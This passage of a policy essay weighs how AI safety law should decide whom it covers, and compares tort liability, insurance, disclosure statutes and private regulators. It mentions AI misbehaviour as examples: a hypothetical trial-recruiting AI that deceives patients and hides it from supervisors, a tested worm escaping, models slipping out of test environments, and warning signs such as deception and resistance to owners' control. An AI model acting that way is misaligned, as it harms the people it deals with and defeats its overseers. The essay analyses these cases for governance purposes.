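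An expiry date would answer much of the objection, but a deadlocked legislature might let the law lapse just when people need it. Letting an agency change the number would be quicker. Anthropic suggests an annual review by an agency, with safeguards against too much discretion. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, which in this field is usually a large AI company.

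### Drawing the line at what a model can do

A capability threshold is based on a model's dangerous abilities, regardless of its size or who built it. These thresholds exist mainly in companies' own safety policies, like OpenAI's test of whether a model helps novices with biological threats. SB 53 now requires large developers to set such thresholds, and to publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state uses compute and revenue to decide which companies are covered but lets those companies set the capability thresholds. This is close to Postrel's nested rules, since each company can use what it knows and critics can compare the results. But a company could set its threshold so high that it never has to act, a weakness nested rules have whenever outsiders bear the risk.

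A legislature could write the capability threshold itself, but it would then need a way to measure that capability. Khan says there are no agreed methods for measuring even cyber, chemical or biological capability, let alone loss of control. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal agency would develop these methods with the companies whose models it would measure. Until such methods exist, two competent experts could test the same model and disagree about whether the law applies.

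Timing is also a problem for capability triggers, because a developer knows its computing budget before training but learns what the model can do only during or after it. A law that applies only to companies that have found a dangerous ability also gives companies a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse, because the public depends heavily on these companies to investigate their own models. They would accept a capability trigger for clearly dangerous behaviour, but only with caution.

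The incentive largely disappears if something else determines who has to test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as a first filter for models that need closer evaluation. A company above the compute line would have to run the tests whatever it hoped to find, and the results would determine whether it had further duties. Some companies might still test badly on purpose, but they could not avoid testing. But the line would have to stay low enough to catch the dangerous models. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train such models may fall, and says that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

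### Drawing the line around the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would draw the line by company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect such a line to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators who are not engineers can also track a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

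They compare AI with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank becomes badly run, so American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. AI companies seem more like banks in this respect. For instance, a company might let a spy steal the method for training a powerful model, or combine two models that are harmless separately. A law about individual models could miss both.

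A company could try to escape rules that apply by company by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the same purpose.

They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. They think the leading companies would still need their own rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

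Hayek's demand for equality raises another difficulty. The sample text names no company, but Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are only five to ten US frontier developers, and any legislator could list them. As with the tariff on Alpine cows, supporters have to explain how the chosen feature relates to the danger. They have a reasonable answer for research spending, since building the most capable models is extremely expensive. Revenue is harder to defend. It indicates whether a company can afford compliance, which is a decent reason to spare small companies, but a very well-funded startup could train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything.

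California would give such a startup the lighter duties. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that circulated in the House of Representatives in June 2026, might impose none on it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, even the draft's lower tier applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A test based on spending would cover the startup, but lawyers could dispute whether research on robots or weather forecasting counted toward the total.

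### Reasoning models, distillation and constant updates

In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released the first version of o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. It had been trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and its answers improved when it had longer to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the compute a model uses to think after release still doesn't count as training.

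*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that huge training runs were convenient for regulators, who could track the chips and electricity involved and roughly predict what the resulting model could do. Regulators lose these advantages with reasoning models. A capability test works better for such models, provided that testers allow as much thinking time as a determined criminal would pay for. A company threshold would have covered OpenAI regardless of what it released.

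Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a problem for thresholds based on compute or company size. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A distilled model can therefore be highly capable while remaining far below a compute threshold, and a small company that produces one may fall below the size threshold too. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Alston & Bird. The definition that replaced it depends on computing power. A capability threshold would apply to the distilled model directly, but someone would have to know the model existed and test it.

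Continual updating makes it unclear when a changed model counts as a new one. If models start learning while people use them, every conversation might count towards the compute total, and capability test results might apply only to last month's version. SB 53 requires each large company to explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The question matters less under a company threshold, because the law can require regular reports on everything the company trains or runs, however it divides its work into models.

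### The three lines on the five tests

| Test | Compute | Capability | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Leaves methods free, but rewards engineers for staying just under the line. | Uses what developers know, but may discourage them from finding out more. | Hardly affects how anyone trains a model. |
| Generic units | Operations are generic, but the number picks out one generation of models. | Describes a danger that any system might pose. | General wording covers a few companies everyone can name. |
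| Commitments | Developers know before training whether they are covered, but the number ages in a year or two. | The wording can last, but experts may disagree about the result. | Companies can plan around it for years. |
| Criticism and competition | Spares newcomers at first and catches them later. | Testing could be expensive for a small newcomer. | Spares newcomers, including any dangerous ones. |
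| Nested frameworks | Compatible with them, but states may count differently. | Companies and auditors can offer competing tests if the law lets them. | Compatible with them. |

A capability threshold does best on the generic-units criterion, because a law against helping novices make biological weapons would still make sense if nobody used today's kind of model. It is an acceptable trigger for heavier duties once there is a test that independent experts can repeat with the same result. Without such a test, an official's opinion decides who is covered, and the threshold fails the commitments criterion.

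A line drawn by company lasts longer than one drawn by compute or capability. It is a good trigger for duties to test and report, especially if it depends on research spending. Its main failing under Hayek's rules is that everyone knows which companies it will cover. It is not enough on its own once small developers can build something dangerous.

Compute is the weakest of the three criteria over a decade, because it misses small capable models and catches large ordinary ones. It is adequate as a first filter for a few years, which is about all Hammond claimed for it, so a legislature that chooses it should give the threshold an expiry date.

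## General law, liability and insurance

Legislators need a threshold only if they write a law specifically for AI developers, and some dynamists think they should not. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, already applies to AI companies, as do contract and criminal law.

### The case for the law we already have

The law professor Gregory Dickinson defends this position at length in *Law Proofing the Future*. He thinks a new technology seldom changes what makes an act wrong. A robber commits the same wrong whether he uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun.

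Courts have never required a defamatory statement to have a human author, so defamation law can apply to a chatbot's falsehoods, such as ChatGPT's statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Courts ask who published the statement and whether the publisher was at fault. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone company whose directory had changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear." By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of it and went on publishing it.

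Dickinson objects to special statutes partly on historical grounds. In 1901 Minnesota began to require licences for elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. A recent Mississippi law makes social media platforms verify their users' ages, and Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating there. He also warns that every new statute opens settled principles to negotiation, which the largest companies are well placed to win.

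Adam Thierer attacks the alternatives in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in September 2026. He lists moratoria, licences, government "kill switches" and public stakes in the leading companies, and counts more than 1,800 AI bills in the states. He thinks these proposals rest on what Hayek called the pretence of knowledge, the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct it. He is just as suspicious of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and asks whose values the systems would be aligned with. That is a good question to ask about a national plan for AI, but it has less force against a company trying to stop its model from breaking into other people's computers, since almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't do that. In an earlier passage that Reason quotes, Thierer wanted the law to treat algorithms as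 "innocent until proven guilty" and to respond to actual evidence of harm.

The economist John Cochrane also puts the burden of proof on those who want to regulate. In a 2026 interview for the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he said they must document a market failure and show how their regulation would fix it. He complained that nobody had done this for AI. He added that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps.

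Economists' standard candidate for the market failure is that developers do not bear the full cost of the harm they might cause. Tort law is supposed to correct this by making them pay, so the case for relying on general law depends on how well tort law works.

### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

Most claims against AI companies would rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm gets out and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue, and a jury might have to decide whether the company had contained the test carefully enough. The Hugging Face incident in 2026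 was similar but smaller.

Courts usually judge how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of driving his SUV. If he ran someone over, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a company that ran all the standard tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable for harm caused by someone who got round its safeguards, even if its engineers had expected that to happen.

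Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked wheel, however careful its factory was. But someone who claims a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative was available, which brings the standard close to negligence. Courts have also seldom treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. It applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how great the risk is, whether care would reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Training a frontier model might qualify because so few companies do it, but courts rarely add activities to this category.

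An injured person may also be unable to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Dickinson replies that courts have met this difficulty before. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian, and the court presumed carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows. More recently, a California court let claims about suddenly accelerating Toyotas proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify a specific software bug. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would extend this approach. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

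The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $20 million, but the expected harm to strangers is $30 million even with good safeguards. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for that harm and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $10 million and holds the model back, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if the model also gives other people $25 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, strict liability would prevent a release with a net benefit of $15 million.

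Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability and would have the government pay for the wider benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that a company facing strict liability has a reason to invent better safeguards, because it pays if the standard ones fail. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

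Dickinson does not choose among these approaches. He thinks many of them could work and that judges can adapt them case by case. But a developer planning a release this year does not know which one a court will apply, and the answer could differ in each of the fifty states.

### Shavell's conditions

Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between the two:

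- Liability has the advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than officials do, because they can choose their own precautions.
- Regulation has the advantage when those people could not pay for all the harm they might do.
- Regulation also has the advantage when they might never face a lawsuit.
- Liability is often cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after an injury, while a regulator must supervise everyone.

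AI companies know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, and cost probably does too. But the chance that a company will escape a lawsuit weighs against it. Someone who loses their savings to a hacker may never learn that the hacker used AI, let alone which model. Other incidents may stay hidden for a while. The Institute for Law & AI mentions two, at the software repository RubyGems and at an Australian government health portal, that happened before the Hugging Face breach but came to light after it.

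In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that either liability or regulation could be better than the other, but that using both is generally best because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A regulator may not know how great a risk is, while a company may know but expect to avoid paying for the harm it causes.

### A harm larger than the company

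People who cannot pay all the damages they would owe are called "judgment-proof." Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that companies can be in this position as well as individuals. Suppose that an AI company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. It has no insurance, so it can lose only what it owns:

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

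expected payment = 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million

The company therefore bears 1% of the expected cost. If it could remove the risk for $50 million, the public would gain twenty times what the measure cost. But the company would save only $10 million in expected damages, so it would lose money by acting safely. It would also have no financial reason to care if the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion. Shavell (2005) points out that people in this position take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often.

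Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it increases what the company owes but not what it can pay. Some frontier developers are worth much more than $10 billion, which narrows the gap. But much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which would probably vanish after a disaster, before victims could collect.

This is the kind of market failure Cochrane asks for, but its size depends on the probability of harm, which he could reasonably dispute. If the risk were one in a billion, the expected harm would be only $1,000.

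In 2024, Anthropic took a position close to the general-law view. It asked California's legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil replies that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that even a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's remedy is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they narrowly avoid one. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a clinical trial deceives them and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a deceitful system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each patient would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages (damages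 beyond compensation).

The remedy works only if near misses are common enough. The $10 billion company above left $990 million of expected harm uncovered ($1 billion minus $10 million). To close that gap,

punitive damages = $990 million ÷ chance of a near miss

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed | Can a $10 billion company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | $4.95 billion | Yes |
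| 10% | 100 | $9.9 billion | Barely |
| 1% | 10 | $99 billion | No |

Under the same formula, a $2 billion award in the clinical trial example matches the risk only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 20%, the jury would have to award $10 billion.

Weil accepts the limit. He says that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten per catastrophe would be too few to deter the most extreme risks. If warning shots proved rare, he would consider requiring approval before release.

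American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A legislature could change both rules, but juries would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If one jury put it at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the first award would be ten times the second. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, only earlier and with less information, because no system has failed yet. That is a strong reply to people who prefer licences, but it does not help a company that wants to know in advance what it might owe.

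A company might also reduce near misses without reducing the larger risk, as Weil recognises. It could train its model to stop committing petty deceptions without changing whatever would make the model dangerous if it had more power. Ramakrishnan raises a related objection, that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Near-miss damages could make this worse, because an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be the best evidence for the patients' lawyers.

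The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a version that spares juries the estimate. The title of *Foom Liability* refers to "foom", slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson would make owners strictly liable and charge them more the closer the miss, using the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is the damages, H is the harm done, and lawmakers would fix M and F in advance. N is how many of eight listed warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include theft, self-improvement, deliberate deception and resistance to the owners' control. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 4. An incident that did $9 million of harm with three warning signs would cost the owner $10 million × 4³, or $640 million. With all eight signs, the owner would owe about $655 billion.

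Companies could calculate these sums before taking the risk, which makes Hanson's rule more predictable than Weil's. But the list depends on one theory of how AI becomes dangerous. A model that helped someone design a virus might show only one or two of the signs, however many people the virus could have killed.

### Compulsory insurance

Both Hanson and Weil would also require insurance. Under Weil's version, the amount would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, and a company that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious companies and recommends this over a pause. In the example above, $100 billion of cover would raise the expected payment from $10 million to about $100 million, which is still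 only a tenth of the expected harm.

Premiums might influence managers more than the threat of a lawsuit, because a premium is due now and a lawsuit may never come. But this works only if insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one and charge them differently. If they can't, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers' ability to monitor their customers is often overstated. They add that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find AI catastrophes impossible to price.

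Some insurers have already become less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a legislature made insurance compulsory where nobody would sell it, the law would amount to a ban for any company that could not self-insure.

Compulsory cover could also keep out newcomers, because a startup with a fairly harmless model might not be able to afford a policy designed for the largest developers. Weil's sliding scale is meant to avoid this, but it requires a good way to measure dangerous abilities, and legislators don't have one yet. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for only certain AI applications and strict liability for only some harms, with possibly looser rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

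The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps what they can owe. Weil thinks this would be a bad model for AI. A cap still lets victims of smaller accidents collect, but it removes the operator's financial reason to prevent the largest ones. He also says that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

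### Centrepiece or supplement

Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, with other rules to fill the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues would put regulation at the centre and use liability to fill the gaps. They value tort law because it covers new dangers by default, and because an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

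One of their reasons is that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most claims settle, which leaves no precedent. They also worry about a "winner's curse." Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each makes an honest estimate of the damages it might owe. The company with the lowest underestimate will be the most eager to release its model. Liability would then restrain the four more accurate companies and let the least accurate one go ahead.

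Weil replies that a legislature can settle the liability rules before any case arises, and that an insurer would give a rash company a more cautious second opinion. Both answers are sensible, but they move him away from the general-law position, because a statute imposing strict liability, near-miss damages and compulsory insurance on AI developers would be a special law for AI, even if courts enforced it.

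### Paying for what customers do

Dean Ball accepts that AI companies should pay for their own carelessness. If a model escaped from an internal test and began to defraud people, he would hold its developer liable. He objects to making developers liable for what their customers do.

Ball imagines a startup that builds an automated sales agent from another company's model. A failing business buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames some competitors. The business, the startup and the model's developer might all share the blame. The competitors will want to sue whoever has the most money, which is probably the developer. A judge's ruling could become policy for the whole industry without any elected official voting for it. Ball points out that American law has protected railways, electricity companies, telephone networks and internet firms from most claims about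 their users' misconduct. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he adds that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers also had liability waivers.

These examples show that innovation can flourish under legal protection, but not that it needs protection. Economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found evidence for and against this need in medicine. Patenting of new implants fell sharply after implant lawsuits in the early 1990s made American polymer suppliers afraid of being sued. This supports Ball, because a model developer is also a supplier whose customers build the final product. But Galasso and Luo also found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Health workers who are less afraid of lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment.

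A special exemption for AI developers is also hard to reconcile with Dickinson's argument. He criticises Section 230, the American law that protects websites from claims over what their users post, because it puts online and offline publishers under different rules. An exemption would similarly give AI developers their own rules. It would also insulate them from failure, which Postrel opposes.

Ordinary negligence law offers a compromise. Courts generally do not hold a company liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. The company may have to pay for foreseeable misuse, but only if it failed to install reasonable safeguards. Ball fears that this would penalise companies for candour, since publishing a plan for managing a risk shows that the company foresaw it. A legislature could reduce that danger by requiring companies to investigate risks or by letting such investigations count as evidence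 of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Ball would offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification by a private body.

### Lawsuits and bills

The first important lawsuits concern harm to individual users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. An essay in Big Think uses the case to show how the common law can respond to a new kind of harm before a legislature acts. An earlier suit against Character Technologies, over the death of another teenager, survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Such a settlement may well make companies more careful, but it does not establish what the law requires.

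According to Ramakrishnan, legislatures have begun to pass laws on AI liability, mostly to address harms like these. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law. The RISE Act, introduced the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if they published certain information about those systems.

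By September 2026, liability for AI companies had support from people who agreed on little else. Senator Josh Hawley wanted the companies to pay for any harm their bots caused. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026) agreed with him but complained that libertarians on the right were using liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus is correct that supporting liability doesn't imply opposing regulation. People who oppose regulation because courts will make companies pay still have to explain what happens when a company can't afford the damages.

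### Liability on the five tests

Negligence law meets Postrel's criteria better than any AI-specific proposal is likely to. It lets developers choose their own methods, so they can use what they know. It also doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so it has no category or number that will go out of date. Companies can add more specific rules through contracts, industry standards and insurance policies, and courts will take those standards into account.

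Liability law has a mixed record on commitments. The duty of reasonable care has lasted for generations, but a developer may have to wait years to learn what it means for AI, and the answer may vary by state. The law's record on criticism and competition is also mixed. Newcomers need no permission, and companies lose money when a court rules against them, but fear of that loss gives them a reason not to look for dangers or publish what they find.

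Strict liability keeps most of these advantages, and juries don't have to decide how a careful AI developer would behave. But it is more likely to stop useful releases, so it suits a few unusually dangerous activities better than the whole industry. Near-miss damages are worth adding where near misses are frequent, but the awards would be hard to predict given current knowledge. Compulsory insurance passes the nested-frameworks test if several insurers compete with different safety conditions, but it fails the competition test if only the largest companies can get cover. A general exemption for AI developers would do worse than existing law.

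None of these rules directs an outcome, except compulsory insurance that no insurer sells. General law is therefore enough for harms that a company can pay for and victims can trace. It deters larger harms too little, and after an unrecoverable one there would be nobody to sue. Dynamists who think such harms are a real possibility need at least one rule that takes effect before the damage. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence against the alternatives, reaches the same conclusion. He calls liability alone inadequate and partly perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers are investigating the risks.

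## Disclosure, audits and competing private regulators

Disclosure laws take effect before anyone gets hurt, and they are milder than a licence or a ban. According to Winter and Bullock, the most significant AI safety laws so far mainly require publishing information or reporting it to an agency. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve colleagues argue that disclosure laws give legislators evidence for their next decision. Legislators who act too early may entrench a bad policy, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

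### What the laws require

California's SB 53 first requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, or framework. The framework must address ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the text. For example, a company must set capability thresholds and explain how it reduces the risk of a catastrophe and protects unreleased model weights. The law addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company may change its framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

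A developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but must explain what kind of material they removed and why.

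All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Finally, the law protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address these risks. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) referred simply to "an employee". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed the coverage.

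An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may therefore have no protection under SB 53. Winter and Bullock point out that California already protects employees who report a violation of any law, so the gap affects only those who report dangers that break no law. For example, releasing a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover such cases.

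New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar except for the audits that Illinois requires. Illinois also bars large developers from operating in the state unless they file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the agency no power to refuse a filing because it dislikes the company's safety policy, even though the requirement resembles a licence.

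The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that follow the Code of Practice, which fills in the details, write a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies, and they must send some of this material to the regulator. Winter and Bullock note that the American state laws require much less information.

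| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Yearly independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

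The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about an hour's sales, whereas the European maximum would be $300 million. The state laws therefore depend more on embarrassment, and on what customers and courts do with the information companies disclose.

### The first test of SB 53

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 applied to developers during 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover the OpenAI hack, the year's best-known incident, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, and most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than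 $1 billion therefore usually falls outside the definition.

This is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses let people learn about dangers with the least harm. Lowering the reporting threshold would mean more paperwork, but a short report on each escape from a test environment would cost a company very little.

The state has pursued OpenAI anyway. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, said it had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and had now demanded information from the company. In November it sued, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case is only weeks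 old, so it offers little evidence yet of how well anyone can enforce these duties. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly summaries of incidents in 2027.

### Does disclosure fit Postrel's criteria?

Toner matches transparency and whistleblower protection to the tests of knowledge, commitments and criticism, and audits to those of commitments and nested frameworks.

She is mostly right about knowledge. Developers still choose their own safety methods, and a hospital can compare two companies' reports before buying a model. But outsiders cannot see some of the most useful information, because California keeps incident reports out of its public records and publishes only anonymised, aggregated information. If one company reports a weakness in its test environment, a rival with the same weakness might wait a year for a summary that doesn't mention it. Confidentiality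 probably makes companies franker, but the state could still warn other developers urgently without naming the company that reported the problem.

Commitments gain more from these laws, because a company can quietly break a voluntary safety policy but can be fined for breaking its framework under the laws. The commitments still may not last, since the company can change them by publishing a justification. Companies can also be fined for breaking promises but not for making vague ones, which gives their lawyers a reason to recommend promising very little.

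The clearest benefit is to criticism, because critics can compare companies' policies and whistleblowers can reveal when a company ignores its own. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Without that exception, a company might publish no estimates for fear of getting one wrong.

Toner's claim about audits depends on what the auditors do. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and describes any material failure to comply. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor's payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift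 from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

Auditing makes developers' promises more credible, but it is only a weak form of nested framework, because auditors can compete for customers but all check compliance with the same statute. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, even though this year's fee is safe.

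A company could also pass the audit by following a poor framework. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company's policies are adequate as well as whether it complies with them. But then somebody has to decide what an adequate policy is.

### When disclosure becomes direction

SB 53 avoids that decision. Companies must describe how they "approach" each subject, but no official has to approve the description. An earlier version would have made them describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed both requirements. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature calls it "very light-touch." The EU's AI Office has more power because it can decide that a company has done too little about systemic risk and ask for further measures.

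The best way to tell a framework rule from a safety code is probably by what it lets officials punish. If they can fine a company only for having no safety policy, lying about it or breaking it, the company still decides how to make its models safe. Once they can also fine a company for honestly following a policy they consider second-best, officials are making that decision. They may make it well, but the law is then a safety code, and legislators should defend it as one.

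If legislators stop short of that, "we consider biological risks carefully before each release" might count as a policy. They could prevent this by requiring a policy to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had broken it. The company would have to name a test, a result that would worry it and what it would do next, but it would choose all three. The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

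Disclosure rules can also direct companies less openly. SB 53 makes companies explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices." If officials came to treat any departure from these as suspicious, the largest companies' habits could become compulsory without a vote. Companies would also find it difficult to avoid such rules by leaving a state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and the Illinois law is part of an effort to build a national standard through state laws.

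### Ball's private regulators

Ball has a different answer to the question of who should judge whether a safety policy is adequate. In April 2025 he proposed that several private regulators should do it, in competition with one another:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. They must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer can choose any regulator, or none.
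3. The regulator certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. A certified developer is safe from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Its regulator can also withdraw the protection if it stops complying.
6. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its licence.
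7. The commission can revoke the licence of a regulator that has been negligent, such as one that ignored violations.

Even with this protection, companies would be liable for what their own models did in internal tests, and consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Ball suggests that legislators could narrow the protection further, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let victims try to prove otherwise.

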